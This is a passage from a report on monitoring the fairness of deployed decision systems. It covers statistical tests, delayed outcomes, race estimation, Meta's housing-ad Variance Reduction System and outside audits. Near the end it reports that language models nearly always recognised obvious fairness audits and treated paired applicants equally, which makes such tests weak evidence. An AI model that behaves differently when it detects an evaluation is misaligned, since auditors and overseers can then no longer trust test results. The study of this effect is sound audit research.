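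A longer window reduces noise but can hide a short violation. A 20-point gap that lasts one week averages out to 5 points over a four-week window. The window should also cover whole cycles of the operator's work. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) monitored the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025, using a public database that EU law requires large platforms to report to. Software alone handled over 90 per cent of the Italian and English cases throughout the month. For German, the figure often fell below 80 per cent but rose to nearly 100 per cent at weekends. A one-day window would therefore show a gap between German and English that disappeared at weekends and then returned.

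### How many people a test needs

To tell approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, a standard test needs about this many people from each group:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30 and 35 per cent, $n$ is about 1,370. A lender that receives 50 applications a week from the smaller group would need about 27 weeks to collect that many.

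Even then, the test would show only that the gap was not zero. If the constraint allows a gap of five percentage points and the true rates are 30 and 37 per cent, the lender has to detect an excess of two points. Doing so requires about 8,700 people per group, or more than three years of applications.

Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If a lender with no gap runs 52 independent weekly tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93 per cent. The lender could divide the 5 per cent among the 52 tests, but each test would then need about 3,000 people per group.

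Another option is to add up small excesses over several windows. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind, called CUSUM. Suppose a large lender's limit is five points, the true gap is eight, and each week's measured gap $\hat g_t$ has a standard error of three points. The lender could keep a running total

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+\hat g_t-6.5)$$

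and raise an alarm when it passes about 12 points. With a true gap exactly at the limit, this total gives a false alarm about once in seven years. By my calculation, it detects the eight-point gap after about nine weeks on average. A rule that judged each week separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 27. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps between groups of patients and reports both the detection delay and the time between false alarms, but describes the work as an initial probe. A CUSUM monitor will still give a false alarm eventually if it runs for long enough.

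### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that the operator can check after every decision without adding to the risk of a false alarm. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system treats two groups differently. She starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the system makes one decision about a person from each group, $\hat Y_t^0$ and $\hat Y_t^1$, and her wealth becomes

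$$K_t=K_{t-1}\left[1+\lambda_t(\hat Y_t^0-\hat Y_t^1)\right]$$

Her stake, $\lambda_t$, is the fraction of her wealth she bets, and its sign depends on which group she expects the system to favour. She must choose it before the round, using only earlier results, and it must lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. With a stake of 0.3, her wealth grows by 30 per cent if the system approves only the person from group 0 and shrinks by 30 per cent if it approves only the other person. If both get the same decision, her wealth stays the same. When one group keeps doing better, she bets more on that group and her wealth tends to grow.

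The test raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, so a 5 per cent risk means a threshold of 20. If the system treats the groups alike, every bet is fair, and her expected wealth stays at 1 whatever stakes she chooses. If she had more than a 5 per cent chance of reaching 20 and stopped there, her expected wealth would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5 per cent risk therefore covers the whole life of the system, whereas in an ordinary test it covers only one look at a sample of a size fixed in advance.

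For approval rates of 35 and 30 per cent, the best stake is about 0.11, and a sceptic who used it from the start would reach 20 after about 1,050 rounds on average. In practice she has to learn the right stake, which takes longer. If the rates were 50 and 35 per cent, she would reach 20 in about 130 rounds with the best stake. Each round needs someone from both groups, so the smaller group limits how quickly rounds can be completed.

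A constraint usually allows some gap, $\varepsilon$. Chugg and colleagues handle this by splitting the sceptic's money between two bets, one for each direction, and subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the difference in each. The alarm goes off when either bet reaches $2/\alpha$, from a starting wealth of 1. An operator should allow only positive stakes here. The published rule also permits negative ones, which would let the sceptic profit from a gap smaller than $\varepsilon$ and so raise a false alarm.

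### Detection times

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with a common alternative, which tests one batch of decisions and then collects another if it finds nothing. They used models that violated equal opportunity and versions that they had adjusted to be fair. The betting test almost always detected the unfair model sooner at a given rate of false alarms. Batch testing without a correction for repeated testing was faster in a few cases, but only with false-alarm rates above 50 per cent.

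They plotted the detection times without listing them. Their theory puts the average number of rounds at no more than the order of

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap. The gap was 3.4 points in their credit data and 9 points in their census data, so by this formula the credit model would take about nine times as many rounds. (The main text gives the census gap as 1.1, which is impossible for a difference between two proportions. The appendix gives 0.09.)

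They also ran a fair model for 400 rounds and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test worked unchanged and stayed within its false-alarm limit, although it took longer to detect the gap. Batch testing sometimes exceeded its limit even with the correction. The proof allows the delay after a change to be as long as the fair period before it, because the sceptic bases her stake on the whole history. In the worst case, a lender whose model had been fair for three years might wait another three for an alarm. A monitor can reduce this risk by restarting the bet at intervals. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts in a similar monitor for credit-risk models, though that monitor checks the accuracy of predicted risks, not gaps between groups.

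Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) give detection times for a different sequential test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. They set a limit of five points on the gap between men and women and checked up to 4,000 people from census data, one at a time. The table shows four violations in three models, with 20 test runs for each violation.

| Measure | True gap in points | People checked, on average | Runs that found the violation | Inconclusive runs |
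|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity | 8.2 | 2,492 | 30% | 70% |
| Equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

Large violations were easy to find, but most runs missed an equal opportunity gap about half as large again as the limit.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues also trained models under a demographic parity constraint. On held-out cases from one dataset, a constrained model had a demographic parity gap of 0.4 points but an equal opportunity gap of 32 points. The same kind of model trained without the constraint had an equal opportunity gap of 7.5 points. An operator who monitored only demographic parity would have thought the constrained model almost perfectly fair.

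### Outcomes that arrive late

A bank knows its approval rates immediately, but it can't calculate an error rate until it learns who repaid. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) shows how long this can take. It replays records from a Florida county's use of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as if a monitor had been running at the time. Each prediction can be checked only after two years, so the monitor produced no verdict for the first two years. The paper treats this delay as minor because such tools stay in use for a long time, but it matters to every defendant scored in the meantime.

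The delay adds to the time needed to collect a sample. Suppose 50 women who would repay apply to a lender each week, and the lender learns after a year whether a borrower has repaid. Collecting 1,370 outcomes for these women takes 27 weeks of applications plus the year's wait, or 79 weeks. By then the lender will have decided on almost 4,000 women who would repay.

Monitors often steady their early estimates by mixing in a prior, an assumed starting rate. The COMPAS replay used a prior of 50 per cent with a weight of 100. If that works like adding 100 cases to each group, as is usual, a real gap between 60 and 40 per cent appears as 55 and 45 per cent once each group has 100 outcomes. The prior can also create a false gap. If the true rate is 70 per cent in both groups, but one has 1,000 outcomes and the other 50, the estimates are 68 and 57 per cent, a gap that would exceed the replay's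 alarm threshold of ten points.

### Outcomes that never arrive

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records can completely hide a gap between groups. Suppose it approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, and 80 per cent of the borrowers in each group repay. Its records then show 48 repayers in A and 32 in B, all of whom it approved. If it measured equal opportunity by comparing approval rates among repayers in these records alone, it would always find 100 per cent in both groups, and so no gap.

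The true rates depend on how many of the people the lender refused would have repaid. If none of the 40 refused applicants in A would have repaid, the lender approved all of A's repayers. If all 40 would have repaid, it approved 48 of 88, or 55 per cent. The rate for B could be anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent. The gap could be as large as 65 points against B or 45 points against A.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops tests of compliance that account for every possible set of missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that simple ways of handling missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness, and instead predicts them while allowing for errors in the predictions. In partly simulated tests, this method did about as well as one with access to every outcome, but it depends on knowing how far to trust the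 predictions.

The lender could also approve a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, to see how many repay. If half of 200 such borrowers in group A repaid, it could estimate that it normally approves 48 of every 68 group A applicants who would repay, or 71 per cent, with a margin of about three points. But it would have to absorb about 100 defaults. Amsterdam's false positive share avoids this problem because it is calculated only from the outcomes of people investigated.

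### Estimating race from names and addresses

Even demographic parity requires the operator to know each person's group. US law generally bars lenders from recording applicants' race for loans other than mortgages. Regulators have therefore estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Meta also uses for its housing advertisements. Let $a_k$ be the share of people with a given surname who belong to race $k$, and $b_k$ the share of all people of race $k$ who live in a given area. For someone with that surname and address, the estimated chance of belonging to race $j$ is

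$$\frac{a_j\,b_j}{\sum_k a_k\,b_k}$$

where the sum covers every race.

For example, suppose that in a population of only Black and white people, 40 per cent of those with a certain surname are Black, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain area. The chance that someone with that surname and address is Black is then $0.4\times3/(0.4\times3+0.6\times1)$, or 67 per cent. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't true if relatives live near each other.

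Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared such estimates with the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported. They used a version of BISG that also uses first names, and gave each voter the most likely label. This method labelled 65 per cent of Black voters as Black and 32 per cent as white. Of the people it labelled Black, 22 per cent had reported being white.

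These errors can hide a gap because they mix the groups. If the errors were unrelated to a bank's decisions, and everyone were Black or white, the North Carolina error rates would shrink any measured approval gap by about a third. A true gap of seven points would measure 4.6 points and fall within a five-point limit.

If the errors are related to the decisions, they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a bank receives these applications from two districts:

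| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 of 80 approved | 8 of 20 approved |
| South | 16 of 20 approved | 48 of 80 approved |
| Total | 56 of 100 approved | 56 of 100 approved |

The bank approves the same share of Black and white applicants. But if the estimate of race relied so heavily on addresses that it labelled everyone in the north Black and everyone in the south white, the approval rates would appear to be 48 per cent for Black applicants and 64 per cent for white applicants, a gap of 16 points.

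Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance premiums. Based on reported race, the average premium was $2.66 a month higher where Black voters lived than where white voters lived. Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced this difference to $1.71. With the estimated labels it was $3.42, because the labelling errors varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, as did premiums. After they controlled for age, sex and local economic conditions, the difference was $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by estimated race. The premiums were local averages for a standard driver, so the study shows how location distorts the estimates but not how insurers treat individuals.

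Errors in estimated race can distort a measured disparity even when the estimates are accurate overall. *STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of only 15.1 per cent among Florida voters for BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, but it also cites a study of small-business lending in which errors in estimated race changed the measured approval gap by up to 43 per cent.

An operator can keep each person's probabilities of group membership instead of assigning the most likely group. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested this on census data with several racial groups. In the comparison between groups where the probabilities were most informative, the estimated income gap was 0.034, with a standard error of 0.017, against a true gap of 0.028. Another comparison had only about a thirtieth as much information. Such estimates may therefore be good enough to monitor some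 groups but not others.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, proposed a monitor that compares the model's scores and so does not have to wait for outcomes. It sorts each group's scores and divides them into equal bins, such as tenths. For each bin $b$, it then calculates

$$\text{QDD}_b=\text{average score of group 1 in bin }b-\text{average score of group 2 in bin }b$$

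Quantile Demographic Disparity (QDD) compares, for example, the top tenth of each group, which can reveal a difference that a single cut-off misses. FairCanary also estimates how much each input contributed to that difference.

Ghosh and colleagues tested it on a simulated model that predicted salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, they introduced an error that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. The average gap went from $156 in women's favour to $8,677 against them, and FairCanary correctly traced most of it to education. (One in five job seekers had a postgraduate degree, worth $20,000 in the salary formula, so the stated settings imply a fall of only about $4,000.)

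The share of people predicted to earn more than $50,000, $100,000 or $200,000 differed between groups by at most 8.3 points, below the study's alarm threshold of 20 points. The ratio of the shares raised an alarm only at $200,000. These results partly reflect lenient thresholds, since an operator with a five-point limit on the difference would have caught an error at $100,000.

A monitor that uses only scores can't detect a pure concept shift, which leaves the scores unchanged even if the equal opportunity gap grows. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using QDD alongside outcome-based measures, because scores alone cannot show how much discrimination occurs.

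### What a commercial alarm establishes

Nigenda and colleagues tested SageMaker's alarm rule with different allowed ranges on census data that had a gap of 19.9 points between groups. With about 2,000 cases, the rule was almost always right. With about 200, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time when the range was either zero or wide enough to include the gap, and slightly less reliable when the range was ±10.9 points. They then set the default sample size at 200 and the number of random redraws at five.

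These defaults suit large violations. With a five-point limit, a 20-point gap is far easier to detect than a seven-point gap. Five redraws also give an erratic interval, whose width is typically wrong by about a third. Nigenda and colleagues' test was less accurate with five redraws when the gap was within the allowed range. The service cannot calculate measures that depend on outcomes until the customer supplies the outcomes and matches them to the original predictions.

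Amazon closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. Existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Clarify availability change*, which covers the companion tool that calculates the bias measures, advises customers to compute these measures with their own code and run it on a schedule. Customers then have to choose the interval and alarm rule themselves. *AIF360* and *Fairlearn*, two free, open-source fairness toolkits, evaluate a model at a single point in time, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. FairMon is also free and runs continuously, but its users have to write their own alarm conditions.

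An alarm from any of these tools shows that a measured figure has probably moved outside its range, but not why. Davis and colleagues describe a hospital system that used a model to predict suicidal behaviour. For about a year, roughly one in 19 of the patients it flagged went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021, the figure suddenly fell to one in 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was still one in 22, so the model had not deteriorated. Retraining it in response to the alarm would have been a mistake, and the staff could tell only because they knew when its use had changed.

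## Whether run-time enforcement works in a live system: Meta's housing advertisements

While a housing advertisement is running on Facebook or Instagram, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) tracks which groups have seen it and automatically adjusts Meta's bids to reduce any imbalance. Meta built the system to settle a lawsuit, so it came with numerical targets and an outside reviewer. University researchers have since tested it by buying their own advertisements.

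### The settlement

An advertiser chooses whom an advertisement may reach, and Meta's algorithms then choose who among those people sees it. On 21 June 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing advertising. It alleged that the algorithms delivered advertisements partly on the basis of characteristics such as race or sex when these helped predict who would respond. Meta denied any wrongdoing, and the two sides presented a settlement the same day. The suit was the first federal case over algorithmic bias under the Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

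Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, gave up a tool that let housing advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers, and agreed to build the VRS. The agreement left the numerical targets for later. In January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta told the court in a joint letter that they had agreed on targets that would rise in three stages during the year.

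The targets apply to the advertisements that people see, so Meta has to enforce them in operation, one advertisement at a time. The settlement does not require Meta to train its predictions under a fairness constraint, and a good result in training would not count towards compliance.

### How the system measures a gap

The basic unit is the impression, one display of an advertisement to one person. The system compares two ratios, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out. The first is a baseline. An advertisement's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. For group $g$, the eligible ratio is

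$$E_g=\frac{\text{impressions of all advertisements shown to eligible people in }g}{\text{impressions of all advertisements shown to all eligible people}}$$

over those 30 days. The delivery ratio covers only the advertisement in question:

$$D_g=\frac{\text{impressions of this advertisement shown to }g}{\text{all impressions of this advertisement}}$$

The baseline gives more weight to people who use Meta's platforms heavily. Suppose an eligible audience has 1,000 women who each saw 600 advertisements last month and 1,000 men who each saw 400. The eligible ratio for women is then 60 per cent, so the system would treat an even split between women and men as an imbalance.

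The gap between the two ratios, which the settlement calls the variance, is

$$V=\frac12\sum_g|E_g-D_g|$$

This is different from the usual statistical variance. It is the fraction of impressions that would have to go to a different group for delivery to match the baseline. Meta calculates it separately for sex, which users report in their profiles, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and addresses. For example:

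| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 55% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 47% | 25% | 19% | 9% |
| Difference in points | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10 per cent. This advertisement just meets the looser of the two target limits, which are 10 and 5 per cent. The measure protects small groups least. An advertisement that nobody in the "other" category saw would also meet the 10 per cent limit, because only a tenth of the impressions would have to move.

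### How it corrects the gap

Imana and colleagues describe the correction from Meta's own publications:

1. The advertiser declares that the advertisement is for housing. Meta also looks for undeclared housing advertisements and refuses to run them.
2. Once the advertisement is running, the software counts its impressions by group at intervals. It adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, then calculates the variance.
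3. When the advertisement has a chance to appear to someone, a machine-learning module decides whether to raise or lower the bid. The module receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race.
4. The adjusted bid enters an auction against other advertisements for the same viewer.

With $m$ for the adjustment, which Meta calls the VRS multiplier, an advertisement's value in the auction is

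$$\text{total value}=m\times\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. It can skew delivery even if the advertiser targets everyone equally. Suppose the bid is 2, the quality score is 0.01, and the best rival advertisement is worth 0.055. If Meta predicts that 3 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men will click, the advertisement is worth 0.07 for women and 0.05 for men, so it wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men. A multiplier of 1.25 for viewers like the men raises its value for them to 0.06, so it wins those auctions too.

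The ranking controller FairCo works similarly, adding a bonus to the items of an underexposed group. FairCo is given each item's group, but Meta's module has to learn from past data which kinds of viewer will bring the ratios closer together.

### The compliance record

The targets concern coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is within a limit. Every four months, Meta had to report its coverage, and an independent reviewer had to verify it. The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) was the first of five public reports with that title. The table shows coverage at the 10 per cent limit for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Advertisements with fewer impressions are exempt.

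| Period | Source | Race: target | Race: result | Sex: target | Sex: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2023 | Guidehouse, June 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.6% | 87.6% |
| May to August 2023 | Guidehouse, October 2023 | 74.0% | 80.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| September to December 2023 | Guidehouse, March 2024 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| January to April 2024 | Guidehouse, June 2024 | 80.1% | 81.4% | 90.2% | 94.2% |
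| May to August 2024 | Guidehouse, October 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Meta met every target in every period, including those for the 5 per cent limit and for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. Its narrowest margin was 1.2 points, for race in late 2023, when the target rose by six points. Even in the last period, about one housing advertisement in six exceeded the 10 per cent limit for race and more than a third exceeded the 5 per cent limit, though the targets allowed larger shares.

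Some of those failures are probably due to chance. If Meta showed an advertisement to 300 people drawn at random from the example audience above, the race variance would average about 3.6 per cent, because random draws rarely match the baseline exactly. With 1,000 people, it would average 2 per cent. This helps explain why coverage was slightly higher for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, at 85.5 per cent in the last period. The system also has more time to correct an early imbalance in these advertisements.

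The U.S. Department of Justice says on its public page about the case that Guidehouse updated the fifth report on 19 December 2024, but does not explain what changed. The department's published copy has the October date on its cover, so it is unclear whether the 83.8 per cent figure comes from before or after the update.

If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain why and describe a remedy. The parties could invoke the settlement's dispute procedure over missed targets only after two consecutive failures, which would cover eight months of advertisements.

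### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in all five reports, which was almost inevitable because Guidehouse applied the same formula to impression counts that Meta supplied for each advertisement, already divided by group. This check would catch an arithmetic error but not a mistake in the counts. Guidehouse had no data on individual viewers, and Imana and colleagues add that it ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs.

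To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented a set of users and advertisements and had Meta process them. This more demanding check let the firm examine three sources of error.

The first was sampling. Meta estimates each baseline from a sample of the eligible audience and aims for 6,000 people. While preparing the third report, Meta found a fault that had made some samples too small. In data from late November and December 2023, about one sample in ten contained fewer than three-quarters of the people requested. Guidehouse considered 385 people enough because that gives a margin of error of five percentage points. But the stricter limit on variance is also five points, so a sample that small could make a balanced advertisement look like a violation, or hide a real violation.

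The fault seems to have had little effect on the totals. More than 99.7 per cent of the samples had at least 385 people. For the fifth report, Guidehouse counted the advertisements with inadequate samples as failures, which lowered coverage on race by only 0.1 points. Meta replaced the faulty software in January 2024.

Privacy noise had a larger effect. In the first set of invented data, it raised the average race variance from 5.0 to 6.7 per cent and lowered coverage at the 10 per cent limit from 96.0 to 85.3 per cent. When Meta processed the same impressions for one advertisement 30 times, the measured variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent. On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse than they were. Guidehouse later found that noise could instead raise coverage in two cases, when many advertisements are just above a limit and when many have very few impressions in some racial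 group. It found that the first case did not apply to the real data, and did not think the second undermined its verification.

Noise can also affect the correction, because the system uses the same noisy counts to make it. Imana and colleagues object that Meta did not tell the public or the reviewer how strong the noise was. However, Guidehouse's fifth report refers to a January 2023 agreement that defines the noise settings, so the reviewer may have known them.

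The remaining source of error was estimated race. Meta assigns a person to a racial group when the estimated probability is at least 50 per cent. Guidehouse tried 60 per cent on invented data and got coverage about two points higher than Meta's at the 10 per cent limit and two points lower at the 5 per cent limit. Part of the difference may be noise, which only Meta's figures included. Meta met its main race target by less than two points in two of the five periods, but that target used the 10 per cent limit, where the stricter threshold would have helped Meta.

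A test of thresholds does not measure how many people Meta puts in the wrong group. As with lenders' approval rates, such errors can shrink a measured gap until it falls within the limit. The VRS would then do little to correct the advertisement further, because it relies on the same labels.

### A test with real advertisements

Guidehouse compared coverage with the targets, so its figures don't show what coverage would have been without the VRS. Imana and colleagues ran the same advertisement with and without the VRS by declaring only one of two copies as housing.

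They could not do this with real housing advertisements, because Meta may reject undeclared ones. Instead they used six others: a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. They expected the hair product to reach mostly Black women and golf mostly white men, and earlier research had found racial bias in the delivery of the university advertisements. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

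The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people it reaches, but it reports their region. Imana and colleagues therefore took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, so that they could tell a viewer's race from their region. They repeated each comparison on three audiences. With six advertisements and separate tests for race and sex, this made 36 pairs.

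| | Without the VRS | With the VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Race variance above 10% | 18 of 18 pairs | 0 of 18 |
| Race variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

Variance by sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so there was little left to correct.

The race result is strong evidence that the VRS does what the settlement required. It also avoids mislabelling viewers, because the voters had reported their own race. One weakness is that only Meta can calculate the baseline. Imana and colleagues estimated it as the average delivery ratio of all the advertisements that ran with the VRS, so those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to it. Their estimate was 42 per cent Black and 58 per cent white. A separate check supports it, since 43 per cent of the listed people whom Meta matched to accounts were Black.

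The test may still have been easier than ordinary use. Guidehouse reported 85.5 per cent coverage for larger advertisements. If each of the 18 advertisements in the test had that chance of passing, all 18 would pass only about 6 per cent of the time. The test audiences contained two racial groups of similar size, whereas Meta's calculation uses four groups and added noise.

The system took a few hours to have an effect, but a short delay need not cause a violation. If 62 per cent of the first fifth of impressions go to Black viewers, against a baseline of 42 per cent, and the rest match the baseline, the final delivery ratio is 46 per cent. That is within even the stricter limit. However, people who would have seen the advertisement in those first hours may never get another chance to see it.

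### Employment and credit

Meta also applies the VRS to employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement does not cover. Imana and colleagues tested this extension with the hair product, again on three audiences.

| Declared as | Share of impressions to Black viewers | Variance from the estimated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
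| None of these | 60–65% | 18–23% |

Meta describes the same system for all three categories, but only the housing version came within 10 per cent. The test used one product and three audiences, which is too few to show how the system treats employment and credit advertisements in general, but the difference was large and similar each time. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta may tolerate more variance where it has no legal target to meet. Meta could resolve the question by publishing its targets and coverage for employment and credit advertisements.

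### Cost and levelling down

Across the 36 pairs, the VRS also reduced the number of people the advertisements reached by an average of 9.82 per cent and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02 per cent. An advertiser whose budget would otherwise have reached 1,000 people would reach about 900.

The auction formula suggests why. To win viewers whom Meta considers less likely to click, the system has to bid more, so the budget runs out sooner. Lowering bids for the group that is ahead can also give up cheap impressions. The two copies had different audiences, so competition from other advertisers could explain the difference in a single pair, but it is less likely to explain a pattern across most pairs.

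The disadvantaged group can gain reach even when total reach falls, so lower total reach does not by itself mean levelling down. Imana and colleagues examined this in the six pairs for the hair product, three by race and three by sex. In their corrected results, both groups lost reach in all three comparisons by sex and in one of the three by race. In another comparison by race, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching gain for the other.

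Levelling down therefore happened in practice, but this evidence is too narrow to show how common it is. It comes from one product, and the clearest cases involved sex, for which most advertisements in the test needed little correction. A modest loss of reach might be acceptable for a housing advertisement if more Black viewers saw it, but a loss for both groups is harder to defend, and the targets do not discourage it. Imana and colleagues recommend requiring that the VRS not reduce an advertisement's total impressions, or having Meta bear some of the cost.

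### What the targets leave out

The targets are based on impressions rather than the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Against an even baseline, its variance is zero, although it reached only one woman. They propose measuring the number of people reached in each group instead. Meta already reports reach to advertisers, so it has the data.

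The targets also give every advertisement the same weight, however many impressions it receives, so Meta could meet a coverage target while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues took almost 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, and assumed that the number of impressions varies similarly among housing advertisements.

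| Limit on race variance | Advertisements that may exceed it | Impressions exempt if chosen at random | Impressions exempt if the largest are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 78.9% |
| 5% | 39% | 39% | 90.3% |

This shows what the settlement permits, but there is no evidence that Meta has done it. In every Guidehouse report, coverage was higher for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, which is slight evidence that Meta has not. However, most housing advertisements are in that category, so a few very large exceptions would hardly affect the figure. Guidehouse had the impression counts for each advertisement, so it could have checked by calculating coverage separately for small, medium and large campaigns, much as Imana and colleagues recommend.

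### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, instead of one $20 campaign with the VRS. In another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns usually reached more people in every group and cost less per person.

This is probably because the algorithm can find the cheapest interested viewers within each small campaign's group, and doesn't have to outbid rivals for less responsive viewers to balance one large campaign. The result suggests that much of the VRS's extra cost comes from its design, and that ads can be delivered fairly for less.

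Replacing the VRS with split budgets would be harder than the test suggests. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, as Imana and colleagues acknowledge, and the number of separate campaigns grows quickly as more groups are added. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers options that target people by race or sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets itself, using its own estimates of race. But to protect privacy, Meta proposed under the settlement to use those estimates only to measure whole groups, and splitting a budget would mean assigning each person to a campaign by estimated race. The VRS avoids this, which may explain part of its extra cost.

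The paper by Imana and colleagues includes no response from Meta to these findings.

### After court oversight

The settlement's requirements applied only during its term, which was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended the term, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the VRS or report on it, though the Fair Housing Act still applies.

Compliance figures appear to be public for only the first five of the ten full reporting periods between the system's launch and April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice last updated its case page in January 2025, and the page lists no report after the fifth. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, updated in November 2025, shows no filings after January 2023. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether the system is still running.

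The VRS corrects delivery without removing the cause of the imbalance. Imana and colleagues ran their tests more than a year after Meta introduced the system, and every undeclared advertisement in the race comparisons was still more than 10 per cent from the baseline. If Meta has switched the system off for housing, a similar imbalance would probably return with the next advertisement. Researchers could check by repeating the paired test, which cost $40 a pair.

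## How outsiders audit deployed systems and how long their findings last

An audit measures a system's behaviour against a stated standard and is conducted or reviewed by someone other than the system's operator. The paired test of Meta's housing advertisements was an audit, and it did not need Meta's permission. Auditors have several other methods, and each can miss violations that another would find. Every result describes the system on the day of the test, and the operator may change the system the next day.

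### Applications that differ in one detail

Researchers have long sent employers applications that match except for the applicant's name, so that any consistent preference must be due to the name. Auditors now do the same with language models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 such requests, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that the same models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. In the new test, the advantage in ratings was about half as large. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the earlier benchmark for hiring, but their data were not precise enough to do so for lending and triage.

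The models nearly always recognised an audit when its purpose was obvious. When two applications differed in only one detail, the models rated them equally, whether that detail was race or a hobby. Equal ratings in an obvious test are therefore weak evidence about how a model treats ordinary applicants, who differ in many ways at once. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic trait that Vohra and Ravikiran measured.

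A paired test holds constant the traits that usually correlate with race, such as address. Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants from a mostly Black district. Two applications from the same address there, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name, would get the same score, even though the model rejects Black applicants more often overall. Paired tests can show that a name changes a model's score, but they can't measure the gap between groups that a fairness constraint limits.

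### Paired advertisements

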